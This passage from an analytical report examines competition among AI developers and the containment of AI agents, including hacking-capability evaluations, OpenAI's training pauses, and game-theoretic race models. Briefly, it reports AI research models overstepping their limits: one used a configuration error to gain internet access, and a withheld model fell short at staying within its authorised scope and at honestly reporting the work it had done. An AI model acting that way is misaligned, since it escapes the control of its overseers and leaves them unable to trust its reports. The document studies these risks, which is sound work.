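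AISI estimated from these results that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. That range understates DeepSeek's lag on long attacks. On "The Last Ones", V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even at release. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so its results may slightly understate their abilities. The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, so an attacker could run more than twice as many attempts for the same money.

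Later assessments suggest that open-weight models are still behind at hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best of them, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Epoch used different tests from AISI, so this does not show that the gap had widened again. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

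According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2 and set a new standard for open-weight models. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 trailed the American leaders by so much. This is plausible because a rival that trains on the answers of a leader's public model will learn little about writing attack code if that model refuses to write it. Followers that depend on distillation could then catch up in general ability while staying behind in the skills that developers restrict most.

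### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not put on general sale, is the closest thing to a test of restricted release. In April 2026, according to AISI, both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to customers on 23 April, so Anthropic's restriction did not keep this kind of hacking ability off the market for long. However, AISI's statement does not establish that the two models were equally good.

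Developers usually work on a leading model for many months, so OpenAI must have been well into developing GPT-5.5 before April, rather than catching up within a month. GPT-5.5 probably owed little or nothing to Mythos Preview. This fits the earlier expectation that restricted release would hinder rivals who rely on copying more than it would hinder rivals with strong research of their own.

Open-weight developers were slower to catch up. GLM-5.2's results matched those of closed models from February and earlier, but AISI said it could not predict from them whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3, released in July, still performed significantly below the most recent leading models. The leading companies therefore kept a large advance in hacking ability to themselves for at least three months, even though one of them was selling access to its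 model.

Anthropic does not seem to have lost much ground by withholding Mythos Preview either. In June it released Claude Fable 5, which matched OpenAI's best public model on Epoch's index. Anthropic had not led that index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

### OpenAI's pauses

The first of OpenAI's two pauses followed the Hugging Face break-in in July. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted form of code execution fairly quickly and then reviewed the other work case by case. The second pause, the two-week halt in reinforcement learning that OpenAI announced on 18 August, was in addition to these restrictions.

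Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. On 18 August, many other jobs involving its new Astra models were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

Six days later the company released GPT-6 Astra, built on its largest training run to date, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The large run it had held back was for future versions of Astra, so any resulting delay would affect a later model.

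Willison noted that at launch Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, no better than OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Meta's newly released Muse Spark 1.3 also scored higher. Astra did better at coding and at handling very long documents. The pause may have contributed to this mixed result by interrupting some of Astra's training, but the scores are not enough to separate that effect from ordinary differences between the models.

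The second pause lasted 11 days, beginning on 20 September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed both reinforcement learning and "internal inference of our frontier models" on 1 October. Inference means running a finished model, so the company had also stopped its own staff from using its best systems.

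This made the second pause stricter than an ordinary halt to training. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. For 11 days researchers lost whatever part of that help came from frontier models, though they could presumably still use older ones.

OpenAI resumed training under a ban on live internet access. This ban resembles isolation more closely than either pause does, and it may be a better test because it can last much longer. If OpenAI's models need the live web, its progress should slow relative to rivals that still allow access.

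### The model OpenAI did not release

In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI gave up only an improvement to its product.

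On 17 November, nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Anthropic had meanwhile moved from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the new Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at a twentieth of the cost, and beat the original GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% at less than a third of the cost. It also scored 1,318 points to Fable 5.2's 1,271 in a ranking of three-dimensional design.

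Developers tend to choose favourable comparisons when announcing a product, so these results do not prove that OpenAI was ahead overall, but they make it unlikely that it had fallen far behind. Investors were also still willing to back the company, which Bloomberg reported was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing until the following year, but Bloomberg did not link the delay to the pauses.

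### Why none of these is a clean test

The pauses lasted about 25 days in total, too short for their effect to show in public scores. At a rate of 14 points a year, OpenAI would have lost about one point on Epoch's index even if all its research had stopped for that time. Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro alone is almost 12 points wide. Much of OpenAI's research continued, so the actual loss was probably smaller.

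OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, slowed down too. It said in a post on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Comparing the two companies is therefore little help in estimating how far a developer falls behind when it pauses alone. A third developer that kept going could have gained on both, but the gain would again have been too small to see in the scores.

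A withheld model can also keep speeding up its owner's research, and this advantage may be growing. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI rates "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development.

Public rankings miss any lead that a company holds through unreleased models, because they cover only models that outsiders can test. For example, OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 but did not release the version that Epoch scored until 16 April 2025. OpenAI's o1 led Epoch's index for most of those four months, although the company had already built a better model. A rival that passed o1 in that period would have ranked ahead of OpenAI even if its model was worse than o3.

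The timing of rival releases is no more reliable as evidence. Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark 1.3 appeared within weeks of OpenAI's first pause, but Anthropic and Meta must have begun work on them before the pause. If a pause prompted a rival to invest more or take more risks, the results might not reach the public for many months.

The cases are therefore better evidence about short pauses than about long isolation. A company with a two-month lead can lose a few weeks and stay ahead, particularly if it has another model nearly ready. But no public model since GPT-4 has stayed in first place for 100 days, so a competitor would very probably pass a leader that made no progress for three or four months.

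## Why would a developer loosen the limits on its AI to win?

A developer gains by loosening the limits on its AI if the extra access improves its chance of winning by more than it adds to the danger the developer itself faces. When leads last about two months, even a modest gain in speed or ability could decide who is in front. Rivalry also weakens the incentive to be cautious, because once one developer has taken a risk that threatens everybody, the others get little safety from their own caution. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) includes both effects in a small formal model.

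### The choice each developer faces

In Polborn's model, several players develop the same risky technology, and each chooses a level x between zero and some maximum. For AI, Polborn describes x as a measure of what the system may do independently. A higher x makes the system stronger in competition but also more dangerous. There is a critical level of x, the same for every player, but nobody knows where it is. If any player reaches it, a catastrophe occurs and every player loses 1. Let F(x) be the probability that the critical level is no higher than x. The probability of catastrophe is then F evaluated at the highest x that any player chooses. The risk is a shared hazard because a single developer can create it for everyone.

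If there is no catastrophe, player i wins with probability

xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + …),

where the sum runs over all players. The winner gets a prize worth π and the others get nothing. The exponent α is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small advantage raises the chance of winning. If one of two rivals sets x 10% higher than the other, it wins 55% of the time when α = 2 and 68% of the time when α = 8. Each player's expected payoff is

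(1 − F) × (chance of winning) × π − F,

with F taken at the highest x.

π is the value of the prize relative to the harm of catastrophe. A developer with π = 0.5 would barely be willing to accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe for a two-in-three chance of winning. Polborn illustrates π = 0 with Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, whose colleagues feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the ocean. Compton's first reaction was that Nazi rule would be better than any chance of ending humanity. He later agreed to go ahead if the probability was below about three in a million.

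### Why everyone ends up at the same level

Suppose developer A has looser limits than developer B. A's choice alone determines the risk, so B's stricter limits don't reduce it. If B relaxes its limits to A's level, it improves its chance of winning without adding danger. B should do this however much it fears a catastrophe, as long as it values winning at all. The same reasoning applies to any developer with stricter limits than the loosest one, so in equilibrium, where no developer can do better by changing only its own choice, all developers have equally strict limits.

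Some companies have written a similar idea into their safety rules. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes provisions that let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards.

Only the loosest player has a reason to hesitate, because only its next step increases the risk. If all players are at the same level, the one with the largest π, meaning the one that values victory most relative to catastrophe, gains most from loosening its limits further. If that player would rather stay at that level, so would everyone else. The most reckless player therefore sets the level for all.

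Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a starker result in a model of when to deploy an AI, where a larger catastrophe deters neither player. Both players bear the loss from a catastrophe whichever deploys first, so the loss cancels out of the decision. In Polborn's model, the loss cancels in this way only for players stricter than the loosest one. The loosest player still weighs the prize against the danger it adds, so a steeper risk can restrain it.

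### When the loosest player stops

Suppose all N players are at x and one considers a small increase. Its chance of winning rises at the rate α(N − 1)/(N²x), and winning is worth π if there is no catastrophe, so it gains

(1 − F(x)) × π × α(N − 1)/(N²x).

The risk rises at the rate F′(x), the slope of F. A catastrophe would cost the player 1 plus the π/N it expected to win, so it loses F′(x) × (1 + π/N). The common level can last only if this loss is at least as large as the gain, which rearranges to

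((N − 1)/N²) × απ/(1 + π/N) ≤ xF′(x)/(1 − F(x)).

The right-hand side is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when x rises by 1%. The left-hand side is the largest such fall the player would accept for the prize. When players differ, π is the value for the most reckless one.

Suppose, for illustration, that x can go up to 1, that levels up to 0.5 are safe, and that F(x) = x − 0.5 above that. Both rivals have π = 0.5. A lone developer would win whatever it did, so it would stay at zero risk. With two rivals, the left side of the condition is 0.1α and the right side is x/(1.5 − x), which equals 0.5 just above the safe level.

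If α = 2, the left-hand side is only 0.2 and both rivals can stay at 0.5 with no risk. If α = 8, it is 0.8 and the safe level cannot last. The condition first holds at x = 0.667, where the probability of catastrophe is 16.7%. These payoffs for α = 8 show how the rivals get there:

| A's x | B's x | Risk of catastrophe | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
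| 0.55 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.274 | 0.101 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 5% | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 16.7% | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | −0.375 | −0.375 |

A gains by moving first from 0.50 to 0.55, and B recovers part of its loss by following. At 0.667 each has the same even chance of winning as at the start, but the danger has reduced both developers' expected payoffs by five-sixths.

The 16.7% risk is for the safest equilibrium only. Maximal looseness is always an equilibrium too, because a player who tightens its limits while a rival stays at the maximum becomes less competitive without reducing the risk. In the example, any level of looseness between 0.667 and 1 is also stable if all players share it. The model therefore predicts a risk between 16.7% and 50%, and even for α = 2 it predicts anything from zero to 50%. Polborn mentions an argument that players would settle on the best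 equilibrium, but that requires each to trust the others to do the same.

One reckless rival can make a careful developer loosen its limits considerably. Two developers with π = 0.1 could stay at zero risk even for α = 8. If one of them has π = 0.5 instead, the safest equilibrium rises to 16.7% risk for both, and the careful developer's expected payoff is −0.125. The careful developer would do better to leave the race, since its rival would have nobody left to beat and could return to the safe level. But players cannot leave in Polborn's model, and with three or more developers, the others would still be racing after one left.

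### How much a small advantage decides

Risk rises quickly with decisiveness. In the example with two rivals, the safest equilibrium has no risk up to α = 5, but the risk then rises to 16.7% at α = 8, 31.8% at α = 12 and the maximum of 50% at α = 20. Risk also rises when the prize is small. In Polborn's own example, where any positive x carries some risk and π is only 0.1, his formula gives two rivals a 6.7% chance of catastrophe at α = 3 and 41.7% at α = 30, if the technology can be that dangerous.

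Two models with different assumptions support the idea that competition can make competitors less careful. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study two states that trade safety against performance, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, study firms that can spend resources on either developing a new product or investigating the harm it might do. In a winner-takes-all contest, each firm spends less on investigating harm than a monopolist would. But when chance plays a large part in who becomes the leader, firms worry less about falling behind, and together they may investigate more than a monopolist.

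How decisive the AI race is depends partly on whether the winner takes the whole market. Polborn notes that the formula for winning can also describe how developers share a market, and customers do seem to divide their use among several AI systems. In a survey of AI chat users, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 170 active users had used an average of 2.83 platforms each. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that many apps on the marketplace OpenRouter also used several models at once. This suggests that a slightly better model does not win every customer, although OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most. Fradkin also found that new models gained users rapidly, so a small improvement may still bring in money quickly.

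The race would be far more decisive if the winner gained control of a research feedback loop that kept it permanently ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that decisiveness is low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works, and high when they are improving an existing technology in ways they understand. Today's leading models look more like the second case, though a new method could still change who leads.

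### Two rivals or many

In Polborn's safest equilibrium, adding a competitor can lower the risk. With α = 8 and π = 0.5, the risk is 16.7% with two rivals and 14.9% with three. A small increase in risk helps a player less when it has two others to beat instead of one, so (N − 1)/N² in the formula falls from 1/4 to 2/9. A third rival also reduces each player's expected prize. This encourages risk because the player has less to lose in a catastrophe, but it would still lose the value of survival, which is set at 1.

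Polborn's result holds only if π is at most 1. For larger values, the smaller expected prize matters more and three rivals take greater risks than two. Emery-Xu and colleagues use a similar measure called enmity (η), which is how much worse a player finds a rival's safe victory than its own. They set winning at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − η and disaster at 0. On that scale π equals η/(1 − η), so the result fails once a player considers a rival's victory more than half as bad as a catastrophe. Someone who expects a rival's AI to bring permanent domination might well feel that way.

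Polborn's proof also considers only small changes to a player's limits, but a player may prefer a large one. This makes no difference with two equal rivals in the example, because each already has a one-in-two chance of winning and each further loosening helps less than the last. With four, each starts with a one-in-four chance, and as a player pulls ahead, each further loosening at first helps more than the last. The formula puts the risk with four rivals at 10.0%, but at that level a player would gain by loosening its limits much further. Checking changes of every size raises the risk in the safest equilibrium to about 11.3%.

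Large jumps can even reverse the result. Suppose that going beyond the safe level brings a 30% risk no matter how far a rival goes, and that a big enough jump wins almost for certain. With π = 0.5, the jump is worth 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.05. If there are two rivals, each can expect 0.25 by staying at the safe level, so neither jumps, but if there are twenty, each can expect only 0.025, so any of them would jump.

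*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. More firms make the race riskier, because when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect reaching their goal to do more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

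The two results cover different cases. In the 2025 model, developers can tighten limits without using money or staff, while in the later one safety requires both. Containment involves both kinds of measure, since a developer can withdraw a permission in a moment but needs engineers and computing power for monitoring. Neither result is secure enough to justify recommending a particular number of developers.

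### What if each system has its own danger point?

The pressure to match a rival depends heavily on the assumption that every developer's AI becomes dangerous at the same level of independence. That assumption makes sense if developers use similar methods and nobody knows how much independence such systems can safely have. If the danger instead comes from flaws in a particular system or its sandbox, each developer adds a separate risk.

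The result changes if each of the two rivals in the example has its own independent critical level. If both choose 0.667, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 30.6%. If one developer returned to 0.5, its chance of winning would fall to 9%, but the total risk would also fall, to 16.7%. Its expected payoff would rise slightly, from −0.132 to −0.129. A developer can therefore gain by being more cautious than its rival, and the two no longer have to end at the same level.

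Other models combine the risks differently. Emery-Xu and colleagues begin with a race in which only the winner uses the technology, so a careful player's restraint lowers the risk only if that player wins. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) also lets the chance of disaster depend on who wins, and compares two ways of combining the players' safety choices.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, vary how closely the risks of two firms' systems are related. A closer relation makes a premature release more likely, because when a firm's own system is safe, its rival's is more likely to be safe too, which gives the firm more reason to release first. But it also lets a firm learn about its own system by watching what happens to its rival's. If tests before release are not very informative, each firm may wait for the other to release first. Players in Polborn's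 model can't learn this way, because they make one choice and then discover the outcome.

### When rivals can respond

Real developers can also observe one another and change their limits. Polborn remarks that if players moved one after another, only the safest of his equilibria would remain. In the worked example, a first mover could do even better. If it chose x = 0.428 and could never change it, its rival would stay at 0.5, because the rival would already have a 78% chance of winning and little to gain from more risk. The risk would be zero, and the expected payoffs would be 0.11 for the first mover and 0.39 for the rival, compared with 0.04 each before. But a developer can loosen its limits at any time, so the rival has little reason to believe a promise to stay at 0.428.

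Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model this kind of continuing response. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of their top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at a rate a with its own capability and falls at a rate b with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which expresses the danger of racing as a constant rate:

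- Below (1 − g)(a − b), lasting restraint is not an equilibrium.
- Between that value and (1 − g)a, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)a, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, values that Fudenberg and Koh use in one illustration, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, a small leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.345 if it races. This small difference is enough to keep the leader racing. If the rival would slow down too, both firms would prefer to slow down. A firm's decision to race can therefore depend as much on what it expects its rival to do as on the danger.

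Fudenberg and Koh study the speed of development, so their conclusions apply to access only to the extent that looser access speeds it up. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models for longer, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This makes secret loosening a particular problem for containment, since rivals can see a new product on the day it comes out but may never learn what permissions a company gives its internal agents.

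### Costs that Polborn leaves out

Polborn assumes that restraint's only drawback for a developer is its effect on the contest. In practice restraint also takes resources, as it did when OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and containment after the Hugging Face break-in. This gives a developer another reason to loosen its limits, even without a rival.

Looser access can also be expensive, and Polborn models this case by treating it as a costly investment. A developer that cares much less about winning than its rivals may then loosen access less than they do. If each further step costs enough, some developers might stop short of the maximum even in a very decisive race.

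The model also leaves out smaller accidents that hurt only the developer responsible. A company whose agent breaks into a customer's network may lose that customer and face legal claims. Such losses restrain a stricter developer even when a looser rival has already endangered everybody. In the table above, B gains 0.086 by following A from 0.50 to 0.55. B would not follow if that step also carried a 50% chance of an accident in which B alone lost more than 0.17, about a third of the prize. Tan likewise finds that making developers privately liable would lead them to take the harm from a catastrophe into account again.

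### Which kinds of access fit the model?

The best match for x is how long and how freely a system may act without approval. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, whose persistence helped it solve difficult problems but also gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. OpenAI paused internal access after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed, then restored limited access with closer monitoring. Permission to run code fits x for similar reasons.

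A developer has little competitive reason to allow live internet access unless it gives the system a real advantage over a stored copy of the web. Access to internal networks makes a system more useful, but much of the immediate danger is to the developer's own files and machines, so others bear only part of the risk.

Computing power, money and laboratory equipment fit less well. They can make a system stronger, but a rival cannot match them just by relaxing a rule, because it has to obtain them first. Equipment for biological experiments also brings dangers that have little to do with how independently a system writes software, so a single x cannot represent a developer that is strict about one and relaxed about the other.

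A system's strength also depends on factors other than access. In Polborn's model, developers with the same limits always have the same chance of winning. But a developer with a better AI system could keep stricter limits and still be ahead, at least until its rivals came close enough to threaten its lead.

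## Does a closer race lead to riskier choices?

In the best-known formal model of an AI race, a smaller lead makes the leader take more risk, because it can take fewer precautions before a rival overtakes it. Results from other models vary more. A developer that is some way behind may gamble to catch up, then become more careful once it has. Two developers that are level may also find it easier to slow down together than a leader and a follower would. The effect of a closer race depends largely on which developer takes the risk and how each weighs a rival's victory against a catastrophe.

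### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's s is the probability that it avoids a disaster. The other teams' precautions make no difference, because those teams never finish an AI. Containment would be one part of s, so a team that gives its system riskier access lowers its safety and raises its score.

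As described earlier, the payoff is 1 for a safe victory, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a rival's safe victory, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking by the smallest possible margin is therefore worth about s − Δ to the follower, while staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The follower overtakes if

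s − Δ > s(1 − e), which rearranges to s > Δ/e.

The most safety the leader can choose without losing the race is therefore s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e. With e = 1, a gap of 0.8 leaves a 20% risk of disaster and a gap of 0.2 leaves an 80% risk. Lower enmity reduces both risks. With e = 0.5, the risk falls to zero at a gap of 0.8 and to 60% at a gap of 0.2.

The leader takes the risk here, but the follower's willingness to take fewer precautions forces it to. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team trims its precautions slightly in response to the other until neither gains by going further. Their formula gives the safest point at which this can stop. If e = 0.5 and Δ = 0.2, it could also stop with the leader at a safety of 0.3 and the follower at 0.1. The leader would lose the race if it became any more careful. The follower could win by becoming slightly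 less careful, but its payoff would then be just under 0.1, compared with 0.15 for staying behind. Across the possible stopping points in this example, the risk ranges from 60% to 80%.

The gap Δ has no units of time, but it can be read as the leader's lead divided by the delay that complete safety would cause. A gap of 1 means that the leader could take every precaution and still stay ahead of a rival that took none. If complete safety would delay a developer by ten months, an eight-month lead is a gap of 0.8, and a two-month lead, roughly the median among recent public models, is a gap of 0.2. These gaps are only illustrative, because the ten months are invented and nobody knows of precautions that would guarantee safety. The length of a lead means little by itself, because two months is ample if good containment takes three weeks but very little if it takes a year.

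Another questionable assumption is that each extra month of delay adds the same amount of safety. In practice, the quickest precautions may remove much of the danger. Suppose safety equals the square root of the share of the full delay that a team accepts. With e = 1, a leader with a gap of 0.2 can still accept only a fifth of the full delay, but this now makes it 45% safe instead of 20%. The risk still rises as the gap closes.

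Enmity depends partly on how the winner divides the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every firm to donate a share τ of its winnings to good causes. If firms consider the donation a fraction w as bad as a disaster, the promise multiplies their enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τw). Donating half the prize with w = 0.5 reduces an enmity of 1 to two-thirds. Losing is then less bad, so a leader whose gap remains 0.2 can maintain a safety of 0.3.

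### When developers cannot see the gap

A close race can change a team's choices only if the team knows, or believes, that it is close. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know their own capability x but nobody else's. With n teams, each then chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams and e = 1, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2. A leader with a capability of 0.9 therefore chooses 0.45 whether its rival's capability is 0.1 or 0.8. If both capabilities were public, the same leader could choose 0.8 against the weaker rival but only 0.1 against the stronger one.

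To compare average risks, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ. A larger μ means that skill matters more to the result and skipping precautions matters less. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams with e = 1:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
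| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, so the winner takes risks only if both teams are weak. This quickly becomes unlikely as μ grows. When capabilities are public, two strong teams can still see that they are close, so the risk falls more slowly. But knowing both capabilities is sometimes safer. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 42% when teams know both capabilities, compared with 56% when they know only their own.

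These results also depend on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably the strongest performer wins. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues give weaker performers some chance of winning, and find that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. States that learn they are far apart compete less, which can outweigh the drastic cuts in safety by states that learn they are close.

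AI developers are somewhere between these cases. They can test each other's public models, but they have to guess at models a rival uses only internally. A developer that overestimates a rival's secret progress would behave as if the race were close even when it had a comfortable lead.

### A follower that gambles

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team chooses once, at the same time. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, instead models two states that can delay deploying a new technology. Each state's knowledge of the technology grows unpredictably, so the follower may catch up with the leader or pass it. In each period, a state can wait until it understands more, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning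 than the weaker one does, but it also carries a greater risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike.

Closeness here means a small gap in knowledge, and its effect depends on enmity. If enmity is moderate, or the follower is too far behind to win even by taking risks, the follower uses a risky version only if it catches up. The shared risk is then higher in a close race. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it uses a risky version while it is still behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

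Stafford and colleagues compare AI developers to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have a fair chance of winning honestly, so they are unlikely to cheat if an official might catch them. Those far behind give up. The temptation to cheat is greatest for a runner who is slightly behind and can win only by taking a shortcut. The leading developer may also take more risk in response, since deploying first would prevent the follower's gamble.

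A developer in the same position might remove its AI's limits because it saw no other way to catch up. The companies whose open-weight models trail by several months might do this, but only if they care a great deal about who wins and believe that looser access would close the gap, so a short lag alone doesn't show that a developer would take the risk.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the danger by encouraging bolder choices. For example, a state might use a version of a technology with a 5% risk of disaster because a more powerful version has a 20% risk. If research halves both risks, the state may accept the 10% risk and switch to the powerful version, which raises the risk it creates from 5% to 10%. If further research cuts the powerful version's risk below 5%, the state is safer than it was at the start. Better monitoring of a contained AI could also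 increase the danger if the developer responded by granting the AI much wider access.

### Level rivals that can pause

A state that has fallen behind can be more dangerous than two states that are level, because it has less to lose by gambling. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and that a catastrophe can be far worse than losing the race. Depending on the gap between the states and how bad a catastrophe would be, both race, both pause, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do so, or the leader pauses while the follower races.

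Whether a pause holds can depend on how much worse a catastrophe is than a rival's safe victory. In a simplified example, a safe victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory 0 and a catastrophe −C, and only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. If two evenly matched states both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. A state that breaks the pause is sure to win but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, so racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. If C = 2, this is 0.55 and the pause collapses, but if C = 3, it is 0.40 and neither state gains by racing alone.

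In the case where one state is behind, it is certain to lose if both pause, but racing gives it some chance of overtaking a paused leader. At C = 3, a victory by racing is worth 0.40, so the follower races because even a small chance of winning is better than certain defeat. The leader can guarantee its own victory by racing too, but this reduces its payoff to 0.40. It prefers to stay paused as long as the follower's chance of overtaking is below about 41%.

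| Position of the follower (C = 3) | Result | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of overtaking a paused leader | Only the follower races | 1.5% |
| 40% chance | Only the follower races | 6% |
| 60% chance | Both race | 15% |
| Level with the leader | Both pause, if each expects the other to | 0% |

The risk rises as the follower closes the gap. Once the follower catches up, the risk disappears if the states trust each other, but without trust they race and the risk remains 15%. Trust doesn't help at C = 2, because each state would rather race even if it knew the other would pause. A follower that put C above about 5.7 would not gamble at all.

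Roussel and colleagues emphasise the danger of near-parity, where they expect the temptation to cut corners to be strongest unless states consider a catastrophe bad enough. The example matches this expectation for C = 2, but being level can be safer at higher values of C. The example leaves out the growth of knowledge in Stafford and colleagues' model, so it illustrates one reason a follower might gamble but does not reproduce their results.

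A pause is also unusually clear-cut, whereas a developer can loosen containment in many small steps, and a rival may struggle to tell when it has crossed an agreed limit. Trust is therefore harder to maintain than the example suggests, even between developers that both fear a catastrophe more than losing the race.

### When safety becomes harder as systems improve

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager give each developer computing power to divide between performance and safety. A developer's share of total performance is its chance of winning. In their base case every developer's system has its own independent chance of causing a disaster, so everybody's choices contribute to the risk. If a developer spends Xₚ on performance and Xₛ on safety, its performance is

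p = BXₚ^β

and the odds that its system causes no disaster are

s = AXₛ^α p^(−θ).

A and B measure how productive the spending is, and α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to more computing power. The exponent θ determines the safety tax, which is how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

If α = β = 0.5 and a developer has a 75% chance of causing no disaster (odds of three to one), quadrupling both kinds of spending multiplies those odds by 4^(0.5 − 0.5θ). With θ = 0.5, the odds improve to 4.2 to one, or an 81% chance. With θ = 2, they worsen to 1.5 to one, or a 60% chance, even though the developer is spending four times as much on safety.

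Whether a closer race is dangerous also depends on the safety tax. Subsidizing the developer that is worse at producing performance brings the two developers closer together. When the tax is low, this is better for overall safety than subsidizing the stronger developer, because neither has to give up much performance to be safe. When the tax is high, developers of similar ability cut back on safety to compete, so it is safer to subsidize the stronger one.

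A large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster as unlikely as desired, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can devote its resources to safety. But a small subsidy may increase the danger. Helping a developer usually improves safety if it is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but can increase the danger if it is only slightly more so.

These results support the view that a careful developer should be well ahead, but suggest that a narrow lead is less useful. They depend on a fixed prize for winning. If better performance were valuable in itself, a dominant developer might keep spending on capability after its rivals no longer had a chance of winning.

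The safety tax for containment is probably above zero. The better an agent is at hacking, the more weaknesses it can find in the connections and software that confine it, as OpenAI's trials with its own agents suggested. Nobody has estimated how quickly the cost of secure containment grows with capability, so it is unclear whether the tax is high enough to make close competition harmful.

### Why more competitors can mean more or less risk

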